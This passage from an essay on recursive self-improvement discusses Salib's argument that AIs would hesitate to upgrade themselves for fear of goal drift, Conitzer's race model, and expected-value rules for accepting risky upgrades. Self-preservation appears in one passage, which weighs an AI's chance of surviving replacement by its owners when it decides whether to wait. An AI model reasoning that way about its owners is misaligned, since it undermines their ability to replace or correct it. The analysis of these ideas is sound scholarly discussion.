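With the single alarm described above, a controller that tests its suspicions on a copy of itself needs to try only the 10,089 flagged actions. It then has to decide whether the copy's values have changed. The copy may lie about its goal, so the controller has to judge the copy by its behavior, for example during a simulated wire shortage.

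Judging by conduct works for a goal such as making paperclips, which the controller can recognize from the results. It works less well for the religious woman. Suppose a copy of her reads the book for her and reports that it has lost its faith. If she refuses to hear the copy's reasons, she learns that the book would change her, but not whether it would do so by telling her the truth. If she hears them, she is exposed to the arguments she wanted to avoid.

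A long series of upgrades raises the same difficulty as Gandhi's pills if each version of the controller judges the next by its own values. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised system may prefer different changes or relax the standard for accepting them. Once such a system selects its own successors, engineers have to recheck whatever they had established about the earlier version.

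The first version could serve as a permanent judge, but it might not understand what a far more capable successor was doing. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares people who face this problem to a dog, which can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park but can't usefully advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

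The law professor Peter Salib argues that suspicion of this kind would stop AI systems from making themselves more capable. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he applies the standard argument for fearing advanced AI to the AI itself.

1. A more capable system can have almost any goal, including one that conflicts with its maker's.
2. Making sure that it has the right goal is roughly as hard for an AI as for people.
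3. An AI able to improve itself will probably understand this before it knows how to solve the problem.
4. So it will put off improving itself until it can make sure that the result shares its goal.

Salib argues that rewards don't settle what a system comes to want. An AI therefore can't rely on giving its successor exactly the same rewards, even though this option might seem to make its task easier than people's. In one experiment he describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in a setting where keys were scarce. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected keys it didn't need. Similarly, an AI that earned rewards for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The first AI would consider that successor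 a failure, even though it would make more paperclips.

His third premise depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving themselves, and giving a successor the right goal. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks this one is the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody can yet guarantee a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

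Gans (2017) had reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. His paperclip AI leaves a specialised, power-seeking AI switched off because the specialist would keep all the resources for itself. The result depends on the assumption that an AI can become more powerful only by building such specialists. Salib's argument does not need this assumption.

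Critics point out that some improvements hardly threaten an agent's goal. A faster processor, for example, may let the controller do the same things sooner. Salib accepts that such changes are less risky, but expects them to add less ability than deeper ones. A reply to *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* raises two other objections: an AI could study itself and experiment on copies far more easily than people can, and it might accept some risk to its goals in exchange for much greater power.

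How much risk is worth accepting depends on the size of the improvement. If an upgrade multiplies output by *k* and has probability *p* of changing the controller's goal, accepting it beats never upgrading whenever

*p* < 1 − 1/*k*

The same rule gave a limit of one in six for the earlier 20% upgrade. For a tenfold increase the limit is 90%, so the controller should take a very dangerous upgrade if its only alternative is to stay as it is.

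But Salib's AI can also wait. Suppose the factory will run for 100 years, and an upgrade that raises output tenfold has a 50% chance of changing the controller's goal if made today. Measured in years of present output, upgrading now is worth 0.5 × 10 × 100 = 500. If the controller first spends ten years making the upgrade safe, it gets 10 years of ordinary output and then 90 years at ten times the rate, for a total of 910. An agent that cares about the distant future should therefore often wait, as Salib predicts.

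The AI's owners might replace it during those ten years. If being replaced is worth nothing to the AI, waiting is better only if its chance of surviving is above 500/910, or about 55%. Salib himself notes that people tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. Competition between AIs also makes waiting riskier, since an agent that waits may lose to one that didn't.

Conitzer analyses such a race between companies or countries. In one version, each party gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI that builds a better one still. If either party starts, everyone bears an expected loss of 1.5, and the loss is no greater if both do. If neither starts, both get 0. But a party that expects the other to start gets −1.5 by holding back and −0.5 by joining in. Conitzer compares the parties to neighbors in a house that may be highly flammable. If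 one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Holding back is best for both, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. Salib hopes AIs could build this trust by letting one another inspect their code.

Conitzer also asked an AI to train a small language model from scratch and then improve it, and the AI readily did both. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because the small model was far less capable than the AI that built it and could hardly threaten that AI's goals.

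Salib's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It relies on a general suspicion that any improved system might have different goals, which applies to every upgrade and so doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, he allowed that an AI might be able to predict a change in its values just before it happened and stop in time, but he doubted that it could do so without first learning to read its own internal numbers.

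The argument also applies only when an AI knows that it is improving itself. A controller could accept the whole argument and refuse to build a successor, but still study ten years of maintenance records because it regards them as information about machines rather than a way to improve itself.
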